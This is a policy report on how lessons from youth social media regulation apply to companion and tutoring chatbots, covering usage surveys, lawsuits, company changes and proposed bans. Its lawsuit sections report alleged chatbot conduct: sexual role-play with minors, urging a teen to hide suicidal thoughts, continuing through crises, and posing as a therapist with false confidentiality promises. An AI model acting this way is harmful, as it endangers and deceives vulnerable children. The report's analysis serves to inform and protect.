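# Lessons from youth social media regulation for companion and tutoring chatbots

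## What social media and chatbots do, and how the rules for children grew

Most teenagers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia now use both social media and chatbots. Social media services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube show people material that others have posted, while chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI compose their own replies to whatever the user types or says. For about a decade, governments and courts have tried to make social media safer for people under 18 through age limits, age checks, design standards and lawsuits, and they are now applying the same measures to chatbots. How well those measures suit chatbots depends a good deal on how the two products work and how they make money.

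### How social media earns money from attention

Most social media services are free to users and earn their money from advertisers, who usually pay a small sum each time an ad appears on someone's screen. Income therefore rises with the time people spend looking. Suppose a video app shows one ad after every ten clips, the clips average fifteen seconds, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand showings. A teenager who stays another hour watches about 240 clips and 24 ads, which earns the company 12 cents. Across tens of millions of users and 365 evenings, this adds up to a large sum. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper from the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributes automatic scrolling, constant notifications and algorithmic selection to this link between time and revenue. Engagement features are the parts of a product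 that make people use it longer or return sooner.

The most important of them is probably the ranked feed, the scrolling list of posts that greets a user on opening the app. Early feeds simply put the newest post at the top. In a ranked feed, software gathers a pool of candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and increasingly from strangers. A statistical model then estimates how likely this particular user is to watch each post to the end, like it or share it, judging by what this user and similar users did before. The service multiplies each probability by a weight that its engineers have chosen, adds up the results and shows the highest totals first. In simplified form:

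score = w₁ × P(watches to the end) + w₂ × P(shares) + …

Suppose a child has a 60% chance of watching one video to the end and a 5% chance of sharing it, while for a second video the chances are 30% and 20%. If both weights are 1, the first video ranks higher, with a score of 0.65 to 0.50. If the company raises the weight on sharing to 5, the second ranks higher, with 1.30 to 0.85. A regulator can ask about the company's choice of weights, even though nobody there picked either video for this child. The child's reaction is then added to the data the model learns from.

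For many children, using social media mostly means looking at a feed. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 65% of social media users aged 8 to 17 mainly read, watch, follow or "like" content, while about a third share, comment or post.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "one mole of carbon weighs twelve", the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and "grams" gets by far the highest. Software picks a fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Companies also train the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output, so that it answers questions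 and declines some requests. This training can also make the model too ready to agree with the user. Because of the randomness, and because each reply depends on everything typed before it, two children who ask the same question may get different answers, and no employee has read either one in advance.

The model does not change between conversations, although a company may later train new versions on what users typed. The surrounding software creates what users experience as memory by saving text, such as a name, an exam date or a quarrel with a friend, and placing it in front of the model when a new conversation starts. A persona works in much the same way. Someone writes a description of a character, the software puts it ahead of the conversation, and the model continues the text in that character's voice. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* describes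 personas that explain a slow reply by claiming to have been away, or that apologise for nagging because they missed the user. The model generates these lines because such a character would plausibly say them, but it was not away and, so far as anyone knows, did not miss the user.

### Companions, tutors and assistants

A companion chatbot is built or used for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI and Replika are examples. Such apps offer ready-made and user-made characters, including friends, romantic partners and anime figures, and most of these characters are highly affirming, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS (2026)). A tutoring chatbot, such as Khanmigo from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, usually teaches by giving hints and questions instead of answers. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini,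 helps with many kinds of tasks.

These boundaries are not firm. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sorts products by how companies market them, but notes that assistants now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation too. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* defines a companion more broadly, as any chatbot that people can use for companionship or emotional support, whether standalone or part of a social app, which covers nearly every general assistant.

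A student can use the same chatbot as a tutor, an assistant and a companion in one evening. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who practises on sample test questions with chatbots, and who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The night before such a test, a student like him might start at seven by using ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for ten practice questions on moles and a hint whenever he gets stuck. At nine he might use it as an assistant, to turn rough notes into a poster for a school club. At eleven, unable to sleep, he might type that everyone else in the class understands this and he doesn't, and keep talking for forty minutes. He would then be using it as a companion, in the same app and on the same account. A rule that covers only chatbots marketed as companions would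 miss that last conversation, while a rule based on how chatbots are used would cover it but might well cover the chemistry practice too.

### Differences that matter for regulation

On social media, other people usually write the posts and the company chooses who sees them, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. The user's prompts also shape those replies, and on companion apps a different user may have written the character. Still, a chatbot company is much more directly involved in producing the text than a social network is in producing a post, which is relevant to who should be held responsible for harm.

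Other people can often see what happens on social media. A classmate can report a public post, a parent can come across it, and a researcher can count similar posts. A chatbot conversation normally has one human participant. The company may keep a log, but outsiders learn of a bad exchange mainly when the child mentions it. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had encountered something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those told a trusted adult about the most recent time it happened.

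Chatbot companies also make money differently from social networks. Companion apps earn from subscriptions as well as advertising, and Issues in Science and Technology argues that attachment helps with both, since attached users stay longer and are more likely to pay for more access. But every chatbot reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, whereas showing one more video costs a social network almost nothing. Under a flat subscription, a very long conversation adds to the company's costs but not its revenue, so the company gains more from keeping users subscribed than from prolonging their conversations. Tutoring companies often sell to schools or parents rather than to the people who use their products.

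Most chatbots have no feed, so a law that requires companies to show posts in date order would not affect them. The nearest equivalents are in the conversation itself, such as a question at the end of each reply or a persona that asks the user to stay. To limit those, a regulator would have to write rules about the model's output.

### How many minors use them

Teenagers still use social media more than chatbots. Cox's *A Digital Divide in American Adolescence* (2026) surveyed 782 American teenagers in January and February 2026, and daily social media users averaged at least 2.8 hours a day on it. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 42% used a chatbot at least weekly and 35% seldom or never did. In an earlier and larger survey, Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), about three in ten teenagers used chatbots daily, compared with 61% who used TikTok daily and roughly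 three-quarters who used YouTube daily.

Chatbots have spread quickly. According to Common Sense Media, about 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networks by 2009, six years after Myspace began, while 7 in 10 teenagers had tried generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different age ranges and defined use differently. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 36% of American 9-year-olds had used one.

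The table below collects the most recent figures. The British social media figures come from Ofcom, as republished by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The Australian figure comes from eSafety and predates the country's under-16 law.

| Use | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Cox: 72% on YouTube and about 60% on TikTok each week, ages 13–17 | Lisbon Council: TikTok 60%, Snapchat 50%, Instagram 44%, ages 8–17 | eSafety: 96% had ever used a platform, ages 10–15 |
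| General assistants and other chatbots | Common Sense Media: 67% had ever used a chatbot, ages 9–17 | Ofcom: 56% use AI of some kind, ages 8–17 | Herbert and colleagues: 78% had ever used an assistant, ages 10–17 |
| Companionship | Cox: 11% of teenage chatbot users | Ofcom: 11% had used AI as someone to talk to or a friend, ages 8–17 | Herbert and colleagues: 8% had ever used a companion product, ages 10–17 |
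| Tutoring | Common Sense Media: 38% had ever used an AI learning tool, ages 9–17 | No comparable figure | Herbert and colleagues: 68% of users wanted help with schoolwork, organisation or problem solving |

A far higher figure for companion use appears in the public debate. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* opens by stating that nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion. The figure, 72%, comes from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that defined companions to include general tools like ChatGPT as well as Character.AI and Replika, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The survey is therefore better evidence that teenagers use chatbots than that they have artificial friends.

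The low figures, in turn, understate how many children talk to chatbots about personal matters, because much of that talk happens on general assistants. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had done so for what Herbert and colleagues class as personal or social reasons, a broad category that includes advice about physical health. Surveys with narrower questions still find many such users. In the United States, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 told Common Sense Media that they had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, and 32% of Cox's teenage chatbot users had sought help with a personal problem. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report a lower figure from Pew's autumn 2025 survey, in which 12% of all teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The figure was much higher in a survey of 5,500 students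 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Taken together, the surveys suggest that roughly one minor in ten uses a companion product or openly seeks companionship from a chatbot, and that perhaps a third of young users have at some point taken a personal problem to one.

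Tutoring shows the same pattern. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, but few of them rely on a product designed to teach. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 4% named an educational tool.

### How the rules grew

Two American statutes from the 1990s still set the basic rules for online services. The first, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996 and stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. Someone defamed in a post can therefore sue its author but generally not the site that carried it. Congress had message boards in mind and did not have to consider services that generate text themselves, as chatbots do.

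The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to those that know a user is under 13. This is a large part of why many products set their minimum age at 13 and ask new users to state their age. The cut-off was a political compromise, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and it leaves teenagers outside the law's protection.

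Parental consent remained the main American tool for two decades after COPPA. The United Kingdom then tried a design code, a set of binding standards for the design of services that children are likely to use. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents about harm to young users, and lawmakers in several countries turned to the subject with renewed energy. Britain's Online Safety Act created a duty of care, a general duty to assess foreseeable harms and take reasonable steps against them. Australia chose a minimum-age law, which bars people under 16 from holding accounts and relies on age assurance, meaning methods of establishing a user's age. In the United States, Congress passed no law on addictive social media and the states became the main lawmakers, as Fazlullah and colleagues recount.

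Rules written for chatbots came last, after families had begun to sue chatbot companies over teenagers' deaths. By April 2026, American trials had also produced verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. That month, Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) challenged the alarm over social media.

| Date | Milestone | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | US Congress passes COPPA | Services collecting young children's data |
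| September 2021 | The UK children's code applies in full after a one-year transition | Online services children are likely to use |
| September 2021 | Frances Haugen discloses internal Facebook documents | Social media |
| October 2023 | The UK Online Safety Act becomes law | Social media, search and other services |
| June 2024 | New York enacts the SAFE for Kids Act, on addictive feeds | Social media |
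| July 2024 | The US Senate passes the Kids Online Safety Act, which then dies in the House | Social media and other platforms |
| November 2024 | Australia's parliament passes the under-16 law | Social media |
| July 2025 | The UK Act's child safety duties come into force, on the 25th by Ofcom's account | Social media, search and other services |
| October 2025 | California enacts AB 1043, on age signals to apps | App stores and operating systems |
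| December 2025 | Australia's under-16 law takes effect | Social media |
| January 2026 | California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, takes effect | Chatbots |
| March 2026 | Australia's codes on age-restricted material begin to apply to AI services | Chatbots and other AI services |
| By April 2026 | US trials over social media addiction end in verdicts against Meta | Social media |

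## Chatbot cases involving minors, and how companies responded

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in the first lawsuit to blame an AI company for a death. Other families later sued Character.AI and then OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and state attorneys general have since filed suits too. Garcia and several other families settled, and the ChatGPT cases are still pending, so none of the suits described here has produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a child's death. Most of what the public knows about the chatbot conversations comes from the complaints, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which excerpts to include.

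### The suits against Character.AI

Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months before he died in February 2024, mostly to talk with a character from *Game of Thrones*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes the conversations as extensive and deeply intimate. Garcia alleged that characters drew her son into sexual role-play, that one presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the app alerted nobody when he wrote about suicide. In September 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had never told him that it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person.

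Character.AI expressed its condolences and denied liability. It also said Setzer had used the app's editing feature to rewrite some of the replies himself. If so, it is harder to tell how much of the explicit text the model produced unprompted. Garcia had also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app.

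In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI over alleged harm to their children, both of whom survived. The parents of a 17-year-old boy with autism alleged that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The family of an 11-year-old girl, who had started using the app at nine, alleged nearly two years of sexualised conversations. In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, sued over her suicide in November 2023, after she had used the app for about three months. They alleged that she repeatedly told a character she was thinking of suicide and that it kept the conversation going without directing her to help. Character.AI again offered condolences and pointed to its spending on safety.

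Court filings in January 2026 disclosed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings did not disclose the terms, and a settlement is not an admission. Settling also meant no jury would hear the full conversations or the company's internal evidence. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), other states drew on Kentucky's complaint in an October court notice that accused the company of marketing the app as harmless entertainment while knowing of serious risks. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Character.AI still faced state and international investigations and private suits in early December 2026.

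### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His father told the same Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had gone from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach". His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and advised him not to tell his parents what he was thinking, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki.

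The Raines also allege that OpenAI could have stepped in. They say its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing then ended the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts a related claim that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

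*Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law-firm article, notes that OpenAI disputes the allegations in its court papers. In its November 2025 answer, the company blamed Adam's misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts can partly be reconciled, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and continue the same conversation after each referral. Much of the dispute is about whether a referral is enough when the user ignores it.

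The Raines' case is now one of many. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve ChatGPT cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, the combined proceedings are in San Francisco.

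Only two of the eight cases in the original request concern minors. The second is that of Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17 and whose father sued in November 2025. In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, lawyers for seven of the eight plaintiffs blame all the harms on one version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o. They allege that it fostered dependency by storing intimate details, imitating empathy, flattering users and being available at any hour. OpenAI responded to the November suits by calling the situation heartbreaking and saying it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The other six cases involve adults, whom a rule limited to minors would not have protected.

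In the most recent case about a child's death, the family of Mathias Habib, 15, sued in October 2026 over his suicide. Unlike Raine, he had had only what his father calls "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the suit with another firm, alleges that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. It describes a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and says that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Even if this is accurate, the lack of another known cause doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused his death. But if the claims are true, a safeguard that looks for long, heavy use or for a user who raises suicide first might have missed him. The lawyers expect the case to join the San Francisco proceedings.

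States have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight attorneys general accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. On 13 October, a mother had filed a proposed class action about children's data. The eight states share a law firm and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are better read as one set of allegations than as the results of eight separate investigations.

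### What the chatbots allegedly did wrong

Five kinds of failure recur in the complaints and in outside tests. Some resemble problems on social media much more closely than others.

The Florida and Texas families both alleged that chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with minors. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites an incident database run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists sexualised role-play by Character.AI chatbots with users posing as minors. Those users were presumably testers, so the entry is evidence of what the chatbots would do, not of how often children encountered it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages.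 *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) goes further, stating that Meta programmed its chatbots to hold such conversations with users as young as eight. As Reuters described them, the guidelines set out what Meta would tolerate, which is serious but not the same as instructing chatbots to hold these conversations.

A partial counterpart on social media is adults who groom children through private messages. The company can ban those adults and the police can arrest them, whereas on a companion app the company's own model generates the messages.

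Garcia, the Peraltas and the Raines all allege that the chatbot kept replying in a crisis when it should have stopped or brought in an adult. Social media feeds can similarly keep recommending material about self-harm to a child who has lingered on it. In 2022 a British coroner found that such content had contributed to the 2017 death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. A chatbot company arguably has less excuse for missing the signs, since the child may state the danger outright in messages its software is already processing.

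**Encouragement of secrecy.** The Raines' allegation that a chatbot encouraged secrecy has little precedent in social media feeds. Children hide accounts from their parents, and groomers tell them to keep quiet, but a feed does not reply to a child who is wondering whether to confide in his mother. Design rules written for feeds are therefore unlikely to cover this.

**Claims to be human or a therapist.** Jones quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by two American consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The promise was false because the company can keep the conversation. Character.AI has long displayed a notice that its characters are not real, but the notice sits at the edge of the screen while the character insists otherwise in the conversation. The nearest equivalents on social media are fake profiles and unqualified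 health influencers. They can also mislead teenagers, but an influencer seldom answers a teenager's private questions for months.

**Safeguards that weaken in long conversations.** In a post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Each reply builds on the whole conversation so far, so hundreds of dark or intimate messages probably pull the model towards more of the same. Social media has no real counterpart to this problem, because a filter that checks posts one at a time should work as well on the thousandth video as on the first. A company that tests a chatbot's safety with single questions may get reassuring results that are a poor guide to how it responds to the users most at risk.

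The complaints also describe dependency, where the resemblance to social media is strongest. Bernard and Hendrix observe that the states treat ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as ways to prolong use, much as they treated Meta's features in earlier suits.

### What the companies changed

The main changes for minors came in bursts, usually within weeks of a lawsuit, a news report or an official inquiry.

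| Date | Company | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis-line pop-ups, a reminder after an hour of use and new limits on content for minors | Garcia's suit, the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers and a promise of parental controls | The Texas suit, the same week |
| August 2025 | Meta | Training chatbots to avoid self-harm, eating disorders and romance with teenagers; fewer characters for them | The Reuters report, two weeks earlier |
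| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raines' suit, a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s | New family suits and a federal inquiry in September; a Senate bill in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans | A promise made in September, on the day of the Senate hearing |
| January 2026 | Meta | A pause in teenagers' access to AI characters | Trials over child safety about to open |

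Outside pressure probably sped up the companies' responses, but we can't tell from the order of events which pressure mattered. Character.AI announced its ban on 29 October 2025, a day after senators introduced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots. By then it also faced several lawsuits from families and questions from a federal regulator. Some of the work must have begun earlier, because building a separate model for teenagers takes more than three days.

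The three companies also chose quite different remedies. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after limiting it to two hours a day and reducing that limit over several weeks. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

OpenAI kept its chatbot open to teenagers, many of whom use it for schoolwork, but changed the settings. Its parental controls let a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager set quiet hours and switch off memory or voice. The parent may also receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress, but can't read the conversations. A teenager can decline the link or undo it later, in which case OpenAI tells the parent. Age prediction is meant to reach users whose parents never set up these controls. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's behaviour, such as the hours when it is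 active. If the estimate is under 18, the software applies stricter limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play and on depictions of self-harm.

Meta cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls is ready, but let them keep using its general assistant. They can still discuss personal problems with the assistant.

Little is known about whether any of these changes protects children. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that most of the safeguards discussed in them were only proposals, and that researchers had evaluated very few.

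### The federal inquiry and the sale of Character.AI

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and inform parents. The FTC used its Section 6(b) power, which lets it demand answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, and one on social media and video services began in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. The FTC had published no findings from the chatbot inquiry by the start of 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since moved closer to a report or to enforcement.

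Character.AI, one of the seven companies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and may soon have a different owner. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits probably contributed, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises high development costs and reports more than $50 million in debt.

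Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company must address privacy and the protection of minors before it sells its data. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until the court knows how the company built them, because the company may have had no right to collect some of the material. The auction went ahead, and on 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and models, with an offer worth over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International reports that the offer includes $24.7 million in cash and that the deal covers 21 million user accounts.

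The chief executive said the new owner was committed to the platform's safety standards. But Character.AI adopted its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as company policy, so the buyer could presumably drop it unless a law, a settlement or the bankruptcy court requires otherwise. The sale still needs the court's approval, at a hearing in December.

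## The view that minors should be kept out until products are shown to be safe

Governments can respond to these cases in three main ways. They can keep minors away from companion chatbots until companies show the products are safe, require companies to design chatbots safely for children, or set a few narrow safeguards and leave most decisions to parents. Supporters of the first approach have little confidence in voluntary measures such as Character.AI's ban. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's new chatbot law, argued that a company should not offer children chatbots it can't make safe for them, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*.

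Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has made the fullest case for this view. She first argued it in an essay, *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, and then in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a policy paper for the Brookings Institution.

### The case for exclusion

The argument begins with how serious the harms can be. Beyond the self-harm, sexual conversations and dependency at issue in the lawsuits, Bernstein worries that chatbots will displace the friendships in which children learn to handle disagreement and embarrassment. Death is irreversible, and a teenager who has spent years with a companion that never argues may find it hard to learn those skills later. The evidence is weakest for the displacement of friendships. Bernstein notes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 minutes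 in 2024, but much of that fall came before companion chatbots existed.

Companies also hold most of the evidence. A chatbot company can count how many hours a 14-year-old spends with one character and how often the conversation turns to suicide, while parents and regulators usually can't. Bernstein points out that companies already collect such data for advertising and for training their models, so she thinks reporting it would be a small burden.

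Supporters also argue that milder measures worked poorly on social media. Bernstein argues that children routinely got round parental controls and that companies had little reason to enforce them. When a Senate committee approved a bill for a federal ban on companion chatbots for minors, Senator Richard Blumenthal told his colleagues, "I'm done with 'trust us,'" according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. Bernstein also argues that competition discourages restraint, because a company that makes its chatbot less engaging loses users to its rivals. Character.AI is a partial counterexample, since it ended open-ended chat for minors before any law required it to, though it did so under some outside pressure.

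The last argument for keeping minors out concerns timing. Bernstein recalls that academics spent years urging companies to build privacy into their products, but by the time the public and politicians listened, social media was already part of childhood and large companies depended on it. She thought chatbots were still at an earlier stage, because their business models were unsettled and children were not yet very invested in them. But users can become attached quickly, and even adults have been greatly distressed when a company changed their companion's personality.

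Whether governments can still keep minors out without much disruption probably depends on the product. Relatively few American teenagers use chatbots for companionship, so a government could still restrict dedicated companion apps without disrupting most teenagers' lives. But many rely on general assistants for schoolwork, and the chance to restrict those without wide disruption may have mostly passed.

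Supporters conclude from these premises that the company should have to prove its product safe. Regulators and families now generally have to show that a chatbot has caused harm, often after it has reached millions of users and without access to the company's records. If the company had to prove safety first, children would not be using the product while its effects on them were still uncertain, as they are today.

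### Bans as product recalls

American law already requires a drug company to test a new drug and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Software generally doesn't need such approval unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would base the requirement on a product's impact rather than its maker's intent, so a product that affects health would need approval even if it were sold as entertainment.

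Bernstein puts more weight on recalls, because approval before launch would do nothing about the chatbots already in use. When a car has faulty brakes, its maker withdraws or repairs it and can sell it again once it is safe. She argues that the proposed "bans" on companion chatbots work in much the same way, since they keep one kind of product from minors until the company redesigns it. They would not affect a chatbot that explains a phone plan or puts together a travel itinerary.

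Most recalls are voluntary, because manufacturers know that a regulator could otherwise force one. Recalling a chatbot should be easier than recalling a car, since the company can disable a harmful feature with a remote update. But no American agency has the power to recall companion chatbots, and Bernstein leaves open whether Congress should give that power to the FDA, the FTC or a new body.

She also argues that a refusal is not permanent. More than a third of drug applications initially receive a letter listing problems to fix, and most companies that reapply eventually succeed.

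### What a company would have to prove

To get approval, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Bernstein doesn't say how large a trial would have to be, how long it should last or how much use is excessive. These details would largely determine whether the market ever reopened.

The guardrails would be the easiest to test. Testers could pose as teenagers in crisis and hold hundreds of long conversations with the chatbot. To measure excessive use, a company could give the chatbot to a limited group of teenagers and record how long they spent on it and how well they slept. Showing that it doesn't displace friendships would be much harder, because the effect might take years to appear. A regulator that required full proof on this point could keep a product off the market for most of a childhood.

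Rare harms are also hard to rule out statistically. Suppose 3,000 teenagers use a chatbot for a year and none of them comes to serious harm. Dividing three by the number of participants, a standard rule of thumb, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Among two million users, that would still allow as many as 2,000 serious cases a year. A trial of realistic size could catch common problems but couldn't show that a chatbot never contributes to a suicide. Bernstein's plan partly allows for this by requiring companies to keep reporting harm after approval.

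### Australia's minimum-age law

Australia's Social Media Minimum Age law, in force since 10 December 2025, is the best-known attempt to keep children out of a product they already use. Platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube must take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. When the law took effect, the maximum fine for a company that failed to do so was A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents can't consent to an exception.

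The duty concerns the company's efforts, so a platform is not in breach just because one 14-year-old has an account. Companies can choose among methods of age assurance, but the regulator, eSafety, does not accept a user's stated age alone. Platforms also must not make government identification the only option. Children can still see whatever a service shows to people without accounts. Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, although many under-16s kept or regained access.

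The law does not cover standalone chatbots, because it applies to services for which letting users interact with one another is a significant purpose. A 13-year-old in Sydney might therefore lose an Instagram account and keep one on ChatGPT. Australia's separate codes on age-restricted material, such as sexual content, do cover chatbots but set no minimum age for an account.

### New York's law on unsafe features

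New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a chatbot law known as S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits twelve features, and a company may offer minors any chatbot that has none of them, although some coverage, including Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), described the law as a ban on companion chatbots for minors. It also applies well beyond companion apps, to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT.

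| Concern | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; claim a personal or professional relationship or the role of an authority figure; mislead minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Building attachment | Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter the user; raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt; use any other companionship or deceptive feature that the attorney general adds by regulation |
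| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse; produce sexually explicit material |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy about the conversations, withdrawal from others or avoidance of professional or adult help |
| Engagement | Put prolonging use ahead of its safety guardrails |

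The student who was frightened of his chemistry test could still get practice questions from ChatGPT, and it could respond when he said he was scared. But it probably couldn't tell him that it believed in him, and when he came back the next evening, it couldn't use what he had said about his fear.

The limits apply to everyone until the company has checked their age, so an adult who declines the check gets the restricted version too. Users who say they are under 18 need no further check, but the company can't take a user's word that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information straight after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it. If a 16-year-old passes a permitted check as an adult, the company is not in breach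 unless it actually knows the user's age.

The law exempts three kinds of system: customer service chatbots; tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance; and systems that a business uses internally. The first two qualify only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant isn't exempt just because someone is using it for research, and a tutoring chatbot may not be exempt either.

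Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not define whether a violation means one child, one conversation or one message. If a court counted each child as one violation, penalties for 1,000 children could reach $25 million. The attorney general can also seek damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The attorney general must also run a website for public complaints.

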